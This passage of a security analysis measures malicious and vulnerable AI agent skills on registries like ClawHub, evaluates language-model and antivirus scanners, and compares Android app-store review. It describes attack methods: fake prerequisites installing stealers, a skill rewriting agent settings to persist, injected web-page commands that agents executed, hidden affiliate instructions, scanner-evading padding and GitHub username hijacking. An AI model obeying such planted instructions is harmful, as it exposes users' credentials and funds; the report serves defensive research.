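| Zhao and colleagues: ClawHub, April 2026 | 627 of 66,157 (0.95%) | 75 of 65,605 (0.11%) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues: skills.rest and skillsmp, January 2026 | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) | 72 of 98,295 (0.07%) |

The first column varies by a factor of 75 and the second by a factor of about three, so the 12% for ClawHub in February mostly reflects how many copies one group had uploaded. Koi's list includes 25 near-identical "wallet tracker" skills with random letters at the end of their names. When publishing takes little money or effort, an attacker can upload a thirtieth copy almost as easily as the first, and the extra copy makes it more likely that a user's search will find one.

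Those copies endangered users, so an estimate of the risk at the time should include them. But a rate that depends on two accounts can fall sharply as soon as the registry bans them. When Zhao and colleagues checked again on 15 July, they could identify only 23 of the 627 in ClawHub's records, and ClawHub had labelled 19 of those as malicious.

The concentration may also partly reflect how people look for malicious skills. Guo and colleagues gathered 703 real ones from ClawHub by starting with public reports, searching for other skills by the same accounts, and recovering deleted versions from the archive. That method is good for studying known attacks, but it can't show how common attacks are, and it finds more of the campaigns people have already reported. Of the 703 skills, 86.3% used a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81%.

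Only twelve skills tried to take over the agent itself. One of these, "project-init", changed the agent's settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again.

Because the real examples were so alike, Guo and colleagues generated another 3,214 malicious skills covering a much wider range of attacks. They included each one only after it behaved as intended in a test. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, detected 88% of the real skills but only 22% of the whole collection. Registry operators who relied on VirusTotal would find nearly all the fake prerequisites and could wrongly conclude that attackers rarely tried anything else.

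### Suspicious patterns and false alarms

The highest estimates come from counting warnings. Zhao and colleagues cite an audit in which the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skills.sh. Snyk found at least one security issue in 1,467 of them (37%), a critical issue in 534 (13%) and a confirmed malicious payload in 76 (1.9%).

A widely quoted figure of this kind comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of 31,132 skills collected in December 2025. The research team overlaps with the one that confirmed the 157 malicious skills. "Vulnerability" here covers deliberate attacks, careless programming, and practices that could be dangerous but often aren't, such as not specifying the exact version of a software component. The share was 67.4% among skills for security testing,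 largely because such tools are supposed to do things that look like attacks.

The 26.1% is a reasonable estimate of what it measures, but it doesn't measure malice. When the researchers checked their software against hand-assigned labels, 86.7% of its warnings were correct and it found 82.5% of the problems. Correcting for both false warnings and missed problems gives about 27%. Liu, Wang and colleagues also reported that 5.2% of skills had severe patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". This is about 30 times the rate that the later study confirmed on the same two sites a month afterwards, which suggests that few of those patterns were attacks.

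Marketplaces' own scanners produce even higher numbers. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. ClawHub had flagged 46.8% of its skills, skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%. The scanners seldom flagged the same skills. Of the 27,111 skills.sh skills that five scanners had all examined, at least one scanner had flagged 8,402, but all five had flagged only 33.

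Because malicious skills are rare, even a fairly accurate scanner can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the harmless ones. The registry would appear to be 5.9% malicious rather than 1%, and about 85% of the warnings would be false.

To see how many warnings were justified, Holzbauer and colleagues looked at the projects the skills came from. A skill that opens network connections and reads passwords looks alarming by itself, but it makes sense in a password manager. They started with 8,153 cases that both a Cisco scanner and a language model had flagged. For 2,887 of them, they had a model compare the skill with the documentation and some of the code around it. Only 15 of those 2,887, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

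The result supports the view that most warnings are false, but 0.52% is probably too low. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can write a project to match the skill. An attacker could also hide a malicious skill in a large, otherwise harmless collection. The study's sample left out ClawHub, where the worst known campaign took place, because its skills have no surrounding project to examine. Two reviewers checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and found all of them harmless, but with so small a sample, they could have found nothing malicious even if about 15% of the flagged projects were.

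The most recent of these measurements has a similar weakness, because the researchers had not finished checking its results by hand. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 6,309 moderately popular skills on skillsmp and ClawHub between 28 July and 25 August 2026. The models flagged 206 as malicious and 132 as suspicious, together 5.4%, but it is not known how many of these verdicts were right. The researchers did read 140 of the skills that the models had passed and found no missed attacks.

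Pandey and colleagues note that 5.4% is close to the 5.2% that Liu, Wang and colleagues reported, and they call this weak evidence for the 5.4% figure. The evidence may be even weaker than they suggest, because both figures come from automated judgements and both methods tend to flag hacking tools. Such tools made up about a third of the listings in which Pandey and colleagues found any sign of a threat. The tools' developers openly offer them for attacks, so they mainly endanger third parties rather than the people who install them.

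### Harmless skills that an attacker can use

A registry with no malicious skills could still expose its users to attack, because honest authors make mistakes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, looked for such mistakes in 48,682 ClawHub skills from March 2026. They confirmed 315 skills (0.65%) that could run text supplied by the agent as a command. In their example, a travel skill asks the agent for a city. An attacker puts a command on a web page in place of the destination, and the agent passes it to the skill.

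The same study shows that a count of known flaws can be misleading without a check on whether they can be reached. Among skills whose software components the researchers could identify, 49.6% relied on a component version with a publicly known flaw, but the agent's input could reach the flawed part in only 3.0% of those skills. The agent was often the weaker point. When the researchers tested 200 flagged skills with a live agent and planted instructions, the agent ran the attacker's command in 48.5% of cases, nearly always before the skill had started. The command reached a flaw in the skill in only 5.0% of cases.

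A skill can also be free of mistakes and still be very useful to an attacker. Pandey and colleagues scored each skill on exposure, meaning how much damage it could do with its access, whatever its author intended. About a quarter of the skills (1,621) scored high or critical, and the models had judged 1,306 of those benign.

An attacker can also turn a harmless skill into a malicious one after users trust it. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly send the user's computer to the author's GitHub repository instead of storing skills themselves. If the author changes their GitHub username, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, but the old username becomes available. An attacker can register it, create a repository with the same name as the original, and supply their own files to everyone who installs the skill from the marketplace. GitHub blocks this only for repositories that have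 passed a certain number of downloads.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested for this by registering the abandoned usernames and checking whether GitHub would let them reuse the repository names, without creating the repositories. They found seven repositories, containing 121 skills, that an attacker could have taken over, and kept the usernames so that nobody else could register them. Half of the affected skills on skills.sh had been downloaded 25 times or fewer, but one had been downloaded 2,032 times. They checked only repositories with at least five stars, so there were probably more vulnerable ones. ClawHub distributes its own copies of skills, which largely protects it from this attack.

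No count of malicious skills would have included these 121, because they were harmless when the researchers found them.

### Choosing the right figure

The size of the ClawHub registry in March 2026 is uncertain. Holzbauer and colleagues report 18,412 skills on the 9th. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, reconstruct a total of 33,399 for the 20th, and Li, Guo and colleagues obtained 48,682 from a public copy of the registry that month. ClawHub's very rapid growth is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Archives may keep skills that ClawHub has deleted, which would raise the apparent malicious rate if many of them are malware and lower it if most are harmless.

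With that caution, each figure is useful for a different purpose:

| Question | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What share of ClawHub was malicious during ClawHavoc? | 12% of listings, February 2026 | Koi |
| What share was malicious after the registry had grown? | 0.95% of listings, April 2026 | Zhao and colleagues |
| What share of skills indexed from GitHub have researchers caught misbehaving? | At least 0.16% of listings, January 2026 | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
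| How many skills contain something worth a closer look? | 26.1%, December 2025 | Liu, Wang and colleagues |
| How many contain an accidental flaw that could let an attacker run commands? | At least 0.65% of ClawHub, March 2026 | Li, Guo and colleagues |
| How many could do serious damage if misused? | 26% of moderately popular skills, summer 2026 | Pandey and colleagues |
| How many skills carry a marketplace's warning? | 6% to 46.8%, depending on the marketplace, March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |

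The confirmed counts are the best starting point for judging how dangerous an open registry is to its users. They suggest that about 1% of listings or fewer were malicious in ordinary conditions, and that the share could reach 12% when an attacker flooded a small registry that had no review. The much larger scanner figures are more useful for deciding how many staff a registry needs to investigate warnings.

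### Downloads and victims

All the rates in the table are shares of listings, not of installs, and the two can differ widely. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills received 47% of all downloads.

Pandey and colleagues provide some of the little evidence on whether popular skills are safer. On ClawHub, 4.6% of the skills in their least downloaded group showed signs of a threat, compared with 2.0% in the most downloaded group. That would make malicious skills a smaller share of downloads than of listings. On skillsmp, where they measured popularity in GitHub stars, they found no such pattern. They also left out the most popular skills of all, which matter most for this question.

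Even an accurate download count could overstate the number of victims. When an attack uses a fake prerequisite, the user or the agent still has to install the second program, and some people will have become suspicious by then. However, Xiong and Zhang warn that ClawHub's counters undercount installs.

Koi published no estimate of how many people ClawHavoc harmed, and the academic teams can't supply one because they examined skills rather than users' computers. Some of the best-known cases had no victims. In a December 2025 demonstration, for example, researchers at the security company Cato Networks showed that a skill for making animated images could install ransomware.

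Indirect evidence suggests that the campaign was profitable. Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled in the weeks after its first report, which suggests that the attackers thought it worth continuing. Atomic Stealer cost at most $1,000 a month, so emptying one well-filled cryptocurrency wallet could have covered the expense. A few victims may have been enough to keep the attackers going, so we can infer very little from the number of malicious skills about how many people lost money or data.

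## Did screening make the open registry safer?

ClawHub began adding gates in early February 2026, within days of Koi's first report on ClawHavoc, but still let outsiders publish. This makes it a useful test of whether an open registry can become safer without closing. Screening probably removed a lot of recognisable malware, but nobody measured the registry the same way before and after, so it is hard to say how much safer users became.

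### The gates ClawHub added

On 7 February OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would check every skill. ClawHub bundled a skill's files, computed a fingerprint of the bundle and looked it up in VirusTotal's records, uploading the files if VirusTotal had not analysed them. Antivirus engines searched for known malware, and Google's Gemini model read the instructions and scripts and summarised what the skill would do. ClawHub automatically approved skills rated "benign", added a warning to "suspicious" ones and blocked downloads of "malicious" ones. It rescanned skills daily in case any turned malicious later. OpenClaw warned that this was "not a silver bullet", since harmful instructions in ordinary language don't match any virus signature.

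A second check, ClawScan, uses a language model to judge whether a skill's stated purpose fits its contents and the access it requests. It was running by 11 February. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) shows that on that date OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated one skill, itself a security scanner, suspicious because its author had not justified risky features such as automatic repairs.

On 1 June OpenClaw announced that it had added SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA. SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model to look for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's stated purpose and what it does. Its findings are only advisory. ClawScan, by then an agent running on GPT-5.5, made the final decision to rate a skill clean, suspicious or malicious, based on the results from SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own static analysis (rules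 that search files for suspicious patterns), as well as the skill's origin and moderation history.

The set of scanners has kept changing. By 21 September, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* documentation page also listed A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, and described VirusTotal as "telemetry". By 25 November, the page no longer listed VirusTotal, and ClawHub had started rejecting any skill that contained compiled Python files, because A.I.G could not inspect them.

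It is less clear whether these checks finish before anyone can install a skill. In February the scan ran after publication. OpenClaw said in June that every skill passed the checks first, but the November documentation still includes a "Pending" status for releases with unfinished audits.

### Harmful skills that passed

Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks, and found five harmful skills that users could still download.

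Two of the skills, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the financial charting site TradingView. They used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc to install password-stealing malware, but the attackers had changed the malware and the server it came from. ClawHub's checks had passed one and given no verdict on the other.

The third skill, omnicogg, had a README file that opened with a malicious command, followed by 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip files that large, and VirusTotal reported this one as clean. The security company JFrog had publicly exposed the skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

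The other two contained no malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering any question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, and its instructions told the agent to always use the links provided, which earned the publisher a commission. To a scanner, it would look like an honest comparison service, which also downloads product data and recommends products. The publisher could change the recommendations by editing the list, and ClawHub's daily scans would not detect the change because the skill's own files stayed the same. However, the website had appeared in earlier attacks, so a reputation check might have flagged it.

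The last skill, letssendit, had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator bought tokens at the lowest price before giving the agents any, and could sell when outside buyers mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Legitimate trading skills also send money to wallets, so a reviewer would have had to understand the whole scheme to see the fraud. The scheme could also harm people who had never installed the skill.

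After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned their publishers' accounts. Unit 42 did not say how many skills it had examined, so the five cases show how attackers got past the checks but not how often.

Other researchers found more. Tencent scanned over 50,000 ClawHub skills in April, and its *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reported both known malware and a newer kind of attack that works through a skill's ordinary functions. Tencent had an interest in the result, since it used the scan to demonstrate A.I.G. The 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed came from a snapshot taken on 20 April, ten weeks after VirusTotal scanning began.

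All but 23 of the malicious skills had gone by 15 July, and ordinary turnover can't explain that. Xiong and Zhang found that 97.5% of the skills on ClawHub on 22 June were still there on 14 July. At that rate, only about 9% would have disappeared between 20 April and 15 July. Somebody was evidently removing malicious skills, but the records don't show whether the scanners found them, researchers reported them or the publishers withdrew them.

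### Three scanners, three sets of warnings

The registry's own data show that its scanners usually flag different skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector for 67,453 skills on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, or 52.8%. Of those flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the whole collection.

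The 81.9% is high largely because SkillSpector flagged almost half of the registry, while VirusTotal flagged 7.75% and static analysis 6.57%. With a gap that large, most of the skills SkillSpector flagged were bound to have no warning from the other two. SkillSpector accounted for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills flagged by only one scanner.

The same problem affects Koc and colleagues' measure of overlap, which divides the number of skills that both scanners flagged by the number that either flagged. The overlap between SkillSpector and static analysis was 10.4%, but it could not have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did. The disagreement between VirusTotal and static analysis is more informative because they flagged similar numbers of skills. They flagged 586 of the same skills, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

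The scanners also differed in which of ClawScan's final verdicts their warnings matched:

| Flagged by | "Clean" skills (41,743) | "Suspicious" skills (25,504) | "Malicious" skills (206) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |
| None of the three | 63.4% | 20.9% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones, a smaller share than it flagged among the clean skills. VirusTotal did nearly the reverse. Koc and colleagues attribute the difference to VirusTotal looking for malware in files, while SkillSpector looks for instructions and permissions that give an agent too much power. They conclude that the scanners complement one another and that a registry needs several.

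That is plausible, but these researchers are not neutral. Two work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which is responsible for the registry, and four work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. Scanners might also disagree because some of them are often wrong. The data can't rule this out, because the verdicts in the table come from ClawScan rather than a human reviewer. ClawScan was given the scanners' results before it produced its verdicts, so VirusTotal's 72.8% partly reflects how much weight ClawScan gave to VirusTotal's results. The paper acknowledges that the verdicts are not ground truth and that language models may share biases.

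The "malicious" label also covered more than attacks on users. One of the 206 was a browser tool advertised as a way to get past bot detection, which mainly threatens the websites the tool visits.

### How accurate are the scanners?

Two independent teams compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgements. Xiong and Zhang had two people assess 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They drew these from 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archive from March, then weighted the assessments to represent all 276. The language-model scanner had flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. The reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

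These figures show that a clean result from all three scanners was weak evidence that a skill needed no further attention. They don't show that a quarter of unflagged skills were malicious, because the reviewers flagged any definite concern, such as one about privacy or money, and the sample included only skills that had not changed since March.

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, used a stricter definition of "malicious", which required an intention to harm the user. They tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. ClawHub's static rules blocked only 7.4% of the malicious skills and none of the harmless ones. Depending on the language model it used, SkillSpector caught 69% to 94% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 7% to 22% of the harmless ones. A.I.G caught 80% to 88% of the malicious skills and raised false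 alarms on 7% to 14% of the harmless ones.

The most common reason for a false alarm was access to passwords, keys or local settings. For example, one scanner blocked ClawCall, a service that makes phone calls for its users, because it sent an access key back to the company that had issued it, which is how most online services identify their customers. The missed attacks were often failures of judgement. In 324 of A.I.G's 412 misses, the model had detected the harmful behaviour and then dismissed it.

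The results may not carry over to a live registry. Nearly three-quarters of the malicious skills in the test were synthetic, and the scanners generally did worse on real ones. Detection rates also depend heavily on which skills are tested. SkillSpector's fixed rules, without the language model, caught 52% of malicious skills in the test by Yang and colleagues but none in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a test with different skills.

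### Why most warnings would be wrong

The balance between correct and false warnings can be worked out for any registry. Suppose a share p of skills is malicious, and a scanner catches a share r of the malicious skills but wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. The share of its warnings that are correct is:

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If ClawScan's 206 malicious verdicts were all correct and it had missed nothing, p would be 206 ÷ 67,453, or about 0.3%. A scanner that caught 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones would then produce about 185 correct warnings and 3,362 false ones, so about one warning in 19 would be correct. For half its warnings to be correct, it could wrongly flag at most about one harmless skill in 360.

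The rates that Yang and colleagues measured would give worse results:

| Scanner and language model | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical scanner | 90% | 5% | 1 in 19 |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 1 in 23 |
| A.I.G with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 1 in 33 |
| SkillSpector with Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% | 1 in 34 |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 1 in 78 |

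None of the registries used Skill-vetter, the most accurate scanner in the test. SkillSpector may do worse in practice than the table suggests. When Yang and colleagues collected its reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills, it advised against installing 45.8% of them.

The answer depends heavily on p, the share of skills that are malicious. If p is based on the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed in April, out of 67,453, about one in seven of the hypothetical scanner's flags would be correct. That is much better, but still too inaccurate for a registry to block every flagged skill.

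Requiring all three scanners to agree would reduce false alarms but let most attacks through. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of ClawScan's 206 malicious skills, so a rule that blocked only skills flagged by all three scanners could have caught at most 14 of them.

A second check on the flagged skills works better in principle. If it also caught 90% and wrongly flagged 5%, independently of the first, about half of the remaining warnings would be correct, though the two checks together would miss 39 of the 206. ClawScan does roughly this when it weighs the scanners' results. In practice the gain would be smaller, because different language models often misclassify the same skills.

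ClawHub avoids blocking thousands of harmless skills by rating very few as malicious. On 31 May it rated 25,504 skills suspicious, about 124 for every one it rated malicious. Users will probably learn to ignore a warning that appears on more than a third of the registry. Koc and colleagues note that software developers often ignore warnings from their own security tools.

### Access that screening leaves in place

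A perfect malware scanner would still leave users with skills that could do serious damage if an attacker gained influence over the agent. The models Pandey and colleagues used classified only 5.4% of skills as malicious or suspicious, but seven in ten skills had at least one powerful capability, such as running commands, reading files or connecting to the internet. Four in five of the most exposed skills were classified as benign.

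The optional list of tools in SKILL.md tells the agent which tools it may use without asking the user, but every other tool remains available, so the list doesn't limit this access. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable settings had such a list, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. The format has no term for access to passwords, so an author can't declare it in the list. In 304 cases, the list made matters worse by including tools the skill didn't appear to need, which the agent could then use without asking permission.

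A registry could use the same information to decide which skills people should review first. Pandey and colleagues found 628 skills with the whole lethal trifecta, and they suggest that reviewers could read that many by hand. Reviewing these skills first would avoid part of the base-rate problem, because reviewers checking for dangerous combinations of access don't need to guess which authors are criminals.

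Pandey and colleagues also compared the two marketplaces and found no visible effect of gating policy. ClawHub had a smaller share of skills with some sign of a threat (3.6%, compared with 6.6% on skillsmp) but a larger share with some risk exposure (65.6%, compared with 39.0%).

They give good reasons not to rank the marketplaces on these figures:

- They selected skills by download count on ClawHub and by GitHub stars on skillsmp.
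- ClawHub's threat rate had been 6.3% when they had examined 862 of its skills, and fell to 3.6% when they added another 1,500.
- Skillsmp may simply list more skills that contain only written advice, which would lower its exposure whatever its policy.
- The warnings, which people had only partly checked, came from a scanner made by their own company, Metano Labs.

Researchers also disagree about which marketplace has stricter screening. Pandey and colleagues cite skillsmp documentation that describes automatic scanning at installation, and they found no mandatory review before publication in ClawHub's documentation. Yang and colleagues list several scanners for ClawHub and none for skillsmp. Because of this disagreement, comparing the two marketplaces can't show what effect screening has.

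### What a fair comparison would need

Between Koi's February audit and the April count by Zhao and colleagues, the number of malicious skills on ClawHub rose from 341 to 627. Their share of listings fell from 12% to 0.95% because people published harmless skills even faster, and the registry grew 23-fold. The rate was 0.3% in ClawScan's verdicts at the end of May, but that figure omits whatever ClawScan missed, so it doesn't show whether the registry became safer either.

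The checks did not reliably stop even a close copy of ClawHavoc's method, as the TradingView skills show. But malicious skills disappeared much faster than harmless ones between April and July, which must have protected some later users. Screening also seems to have made attackers work a little harder, since there is little reason to add 22 megabytes of padding to a file except to avoid a scanner. We cannot tell from this evidence how many people installed a malicious skill, or how many more would have without the checks.

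To measure the effect of screening, researchers would need:

- Complete records. They would have to see every version that people submitted, including those ClawHub rejected or deleted. This has become harder for outsiders. Xiong and Zhang report that a public archive of skill files became inaccessible between March and June 2026, and that ClawHub stopped showing users' comments.
- One definition of "malicious" and one method of detection for both periods, with human reviewers who don't know which period a skill comes from. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), a free version of the screening software, could help by running the same scanners on old and new skills.
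- A count of installs before removal. A malicious skill that stays up for an hour does much less harm than one that stays up for a month, but a snapshot counts both in the same way.
- A comparison group, such as a similar registry that did not change its rules. Otherwise, a campaign that ended for unrelated reasons would look like a success for the scanners.
- A large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.3% to 0.15%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 15,600 skills from each period. They would probably need many more, because malicious skills are so concentrated among a few publishers.

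ClawHub could carry out much of this test the next time it adds a scanner. It could run the scanner for several weeks without blocking anything, recording which skills it would have blocked and how many people installed them, and then turn blocking on. Users would be no less protected during those weeks than before. Comparing the two periods would show whether blocking reduced installs of malicious skills or merely led attackers to publish new ones under other names.

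## Are reviewed stores safer than open distribution?

ClawHub has screened skills for less than a year, but companies have run reviewed stores for phone apps and browser extensions for well over a decade. Researchers have data on both what these stores offered and what people installed from them. The data suggest that a good store lowers the risk of each install. But a store with one of the lowest rates of harmful software can still deliver more of it than all other sources combined, because almost everyone uses that store.

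### Google Play and the alternative markets

Android phones make a good test because their owners can install apps from Google's store, Google Play, from other companies' stores, or from files they download. In *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, Kotzias and colleagues (2020) studied 12 million phones whose owners used one company's antivirus app and had agreed to share data. The researchers identified which program had installed the app in more than 412 million installs between June and September 2019. They called an app "unwanted" if at least four antivirus engines flagged its file. About 60% of the flagged files were adware and similar nuisances, and the rest were malware.

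Google Play accounted for 87.2% of installs and 67.5% of unwanted ones. Alternative markets accounted for 5.7% and 10.4%. The relative risk per install follows from these shares:

(10.4 ÷ 5.7) ÷ (67.5 ÷ 87.2) ≈ 2.4

An install from an alternative market was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. The paper reports a larger gap of 5.3 times, with detection ratios of 3.2% for alternative markets and 0.6% for Play. These ratios count each distinct file once, however many times it was installed.

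The share of a store's installs that are unwanted equals the share of its files that are unwanted, multiplied by how popular those files are relative to the store's average file. If both figures are right, that relative popularity was a little over twice as high on Play (5.3 ÷ 2.4). A smaller share of Play's files was unwanted, but those files were relatively popular. The ratio of 5.3 better reflects how well the stores screened files, while 2.4 is the better guide to the risk of installing an app.

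The same calculation gives some surprising results for other sources:

| Source | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Risk per install (Play = 1) | Risk per file (Play = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Alternative markets | 5.7% | 10.4% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Restored backups | 2.0% | 4.8% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Package installers | 0.7% | 10.5% | about 19 | 4.0 |
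| Manufacturers' and carriers' bloatware | 0.4% | 6.0% | about 19 | 2.0 |

Package installers install files that the owner got some other way, so they are the closest category in the table to sideloading, which means installing apps from outside a store. Bloatware is software of unclear purpose that phone makers and mobile carriers usually put on a phone before selling it. Kotzias and colleagues think these companies were probably paid to install other firms' apps. Phone makers have more control over a device than any store does, and some evidently used that control against their customers' interests.

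Detection ratios varied widely among the alternative markets. Amazon's store had a ratio of 0.7% and the phone maker Vivo's 0.9%, both close to Google's, while the Iranian store Bazaar had 10.5% and Huawei's had 11.7%. Android stores usually scan submissions too, so these figures mostly compare stronger and weaker gatekeeping rather than reviewed and open distribution.

Some of the gap may come from false alarms. One of the most commonly flagged "families" was jiagu, a tool that scrambles an app's code, and both honest developers and criminals use such tools. People who shop outside Google Play may also be looking for riskier apps, so the store may explain only part of their higher risk.

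### The lowest rate and the most harm

Google Play's rate of unwanted installs was 0.42 times that of the alternative markets, but it had 15.3 times as many total installs, so it accounted for about 6.5 times as many unwanted installs.

The shares also show how much different changes would have mattered, if people had gone on installing the same number of apps from each source:

- If the alternative markets had matched Play's rate, unwanted installs on these phones would have fallen by about 6%.
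- If every source had matched Play's rate, they would have fallen by about 23%.
- If Play had halved its own rate, they would have fallen by about 34%.
- If Play's rate had risen to that of the alternative markets, they would have gone up by about 92%.

Weakening review at Google Play, the biggest store, would therefore have done a lot of harm. But extending its standards everywhere else would have achieved less than improving Google Play itself. Even the 23% is probably optimistic, because attackers who lost their other routes would have tried harder to get into Google Play.

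Users can choose between sources by comparing their rates of harm. A regulator who wants fewer victims also needs to know how many people use each source, because the one with the lower rate may still account for most of the harm if far more people use it.

### Google's figures of 50 and 90 times

Google has published much larger ratios. In August 2025, Google vice-president Frey (2025) wrote in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* that "internet-sideloaded sources" had more than 50 times as much malware as apps on Google Play. Seven months later, Forsythe (2026), also at Google, raised the figure to over 90 times in *Android developer verification*.

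Google did not disclose in either post whether it had counted files, installs or infected phones, which countries and months it had covered, or what it had classed as malware. It is also unclear whether the figures are rates. Techzine's *Google to require registration for Android developers, starting in September* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Android Dev Verification Amid Openness Debate* both present them as differences in how common malware is, but Google's wording could also describe totals. The later post omits the word "internet", so its figure may cover more sources. The rise from 50 to 90 could mean that sideloading became more dangerous, that Google Play became cleaner, or that Google measured something else.

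A large ratio is plausible. In the 2019 data, apps that people installed by hand were about 19 times as likely to be unwanted as apps from Play, and counting only serious malware might give a higher ratio. But when Kotzias and colleagues counted files, the ratio for hand-installed apps was only 4. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the unit counted, which Google did not specify.

Google also has an interest in the result, because it owns the store that the comparison favors and used both figures to justify a rule that gives it some control over apps it does not distribute. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't check them without knowing the method.

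### An identity check for every developer

Google's developer verification rule requires developers to prove their identity to Google and register their apps, even if they never use Google Play. According to Techzine, they must provide a name, address, email address, phone number and copy of an identity document. Google confirms who the developer is but does not review what the app does. Frey compares this to the identity check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags. The rule is meant to stop people from coming back under a new name after Google has taken down a harmful app.

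The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). According to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026), it so far applies at participating app stores in those countries. It will extend to the rest of the world from January 2027, starting with seven distributors, including Google Play and the Samsung and Xiaomi stores. Over the following months it will expand to every source, including direct downloads, the subject of Google's malware figures.

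There are several exceptions:

- Experienced users can install unregistered apps from a computer with Android's developer tools.
- They can also use an "advanced flow" on the phone, which Techzine says involves changing certain settings, waiting 24 hours and restarting. Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement* (2026) explains that its checkpoints are meant to resist scammers who pressure people into installing something.
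- Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification.
- Devices that Google has not certified, such as Amazon's Fire tablets, are exempt.

An identity check should help most where a few people repeatedly publish the same malware, as they did on ClawHub. Frey writes that a similar check on Google Play has helped since 2023, but gives no numbers. An identity check would do little about harmful code in an honest developer's app. Kotzias and colleagues found a malware family called Necro on more than 680,000 phones. One of the apps that had carried it was CamScanner, a popular document scanner on Google Play, whose developers blamed an advertising component from another company.

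F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, says the rule threatens its existence and makes Google the gatekeeper for all of Android. The Keep Android Open campaign objects in an open letter that fees, identity checks and Google's terms will deter volunteers and small teams. The makers of the Brave browser object to one company holding a database of every Android developer's personal details.

Google replies that the exceptions preserve choice and that registered apps already make up over 99% of installs. That figure suggests that most users will notice no change. It is much weaker evidence that small developers will be unaffected, because the remaining 1% could include a large number of rarely used apps. The exceptions also don't resolve F-Droid's main complaint, because a developer whom Google refused to verify could reach ordinary users of certified phones only through a process that Google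 deliberately made inconvenient.

### Harmful apps that lasted longer on Google Play

Strict review does not guarantee that harmful apps are removed quickly. In *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps*, Shen, Vervier and Stringhini (2021) used detections from Norton's security app on 11.7 million devices between January 2019 and February 2020. Potentially harmful apps, which included adware, remained on Google Play for 77 days on average and on alternative markets for 34 days. The averages for individual alternative markets ranged from 28 days on phone maker Oppo's store to 66 days on Bazaar.

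This comparison is probably biased against Google. The researchers could not see when a store added or removed an app, so they measured the time between the first and last installs on the phones they monitored. That can only underestimate how long an app was available, and it underestimates more when there are fewer installs. If n people install an app at random times during the L days it is available, the expected time between the first and last install is:

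L × (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

An app that was available for 90 days would appear to have lasted 30 days if two monitored phones installed it, and 81 days if 20 did. Google Play's larger audience could therefore account for part of the difference. Shen, Vervier and Stringhini also suggest that attackers put more effort into Google Play because of its size, and that Google may give developers longer to remove an offending component. Even so, 77 days is a lower bound, and a long time to leave a harmful app available.

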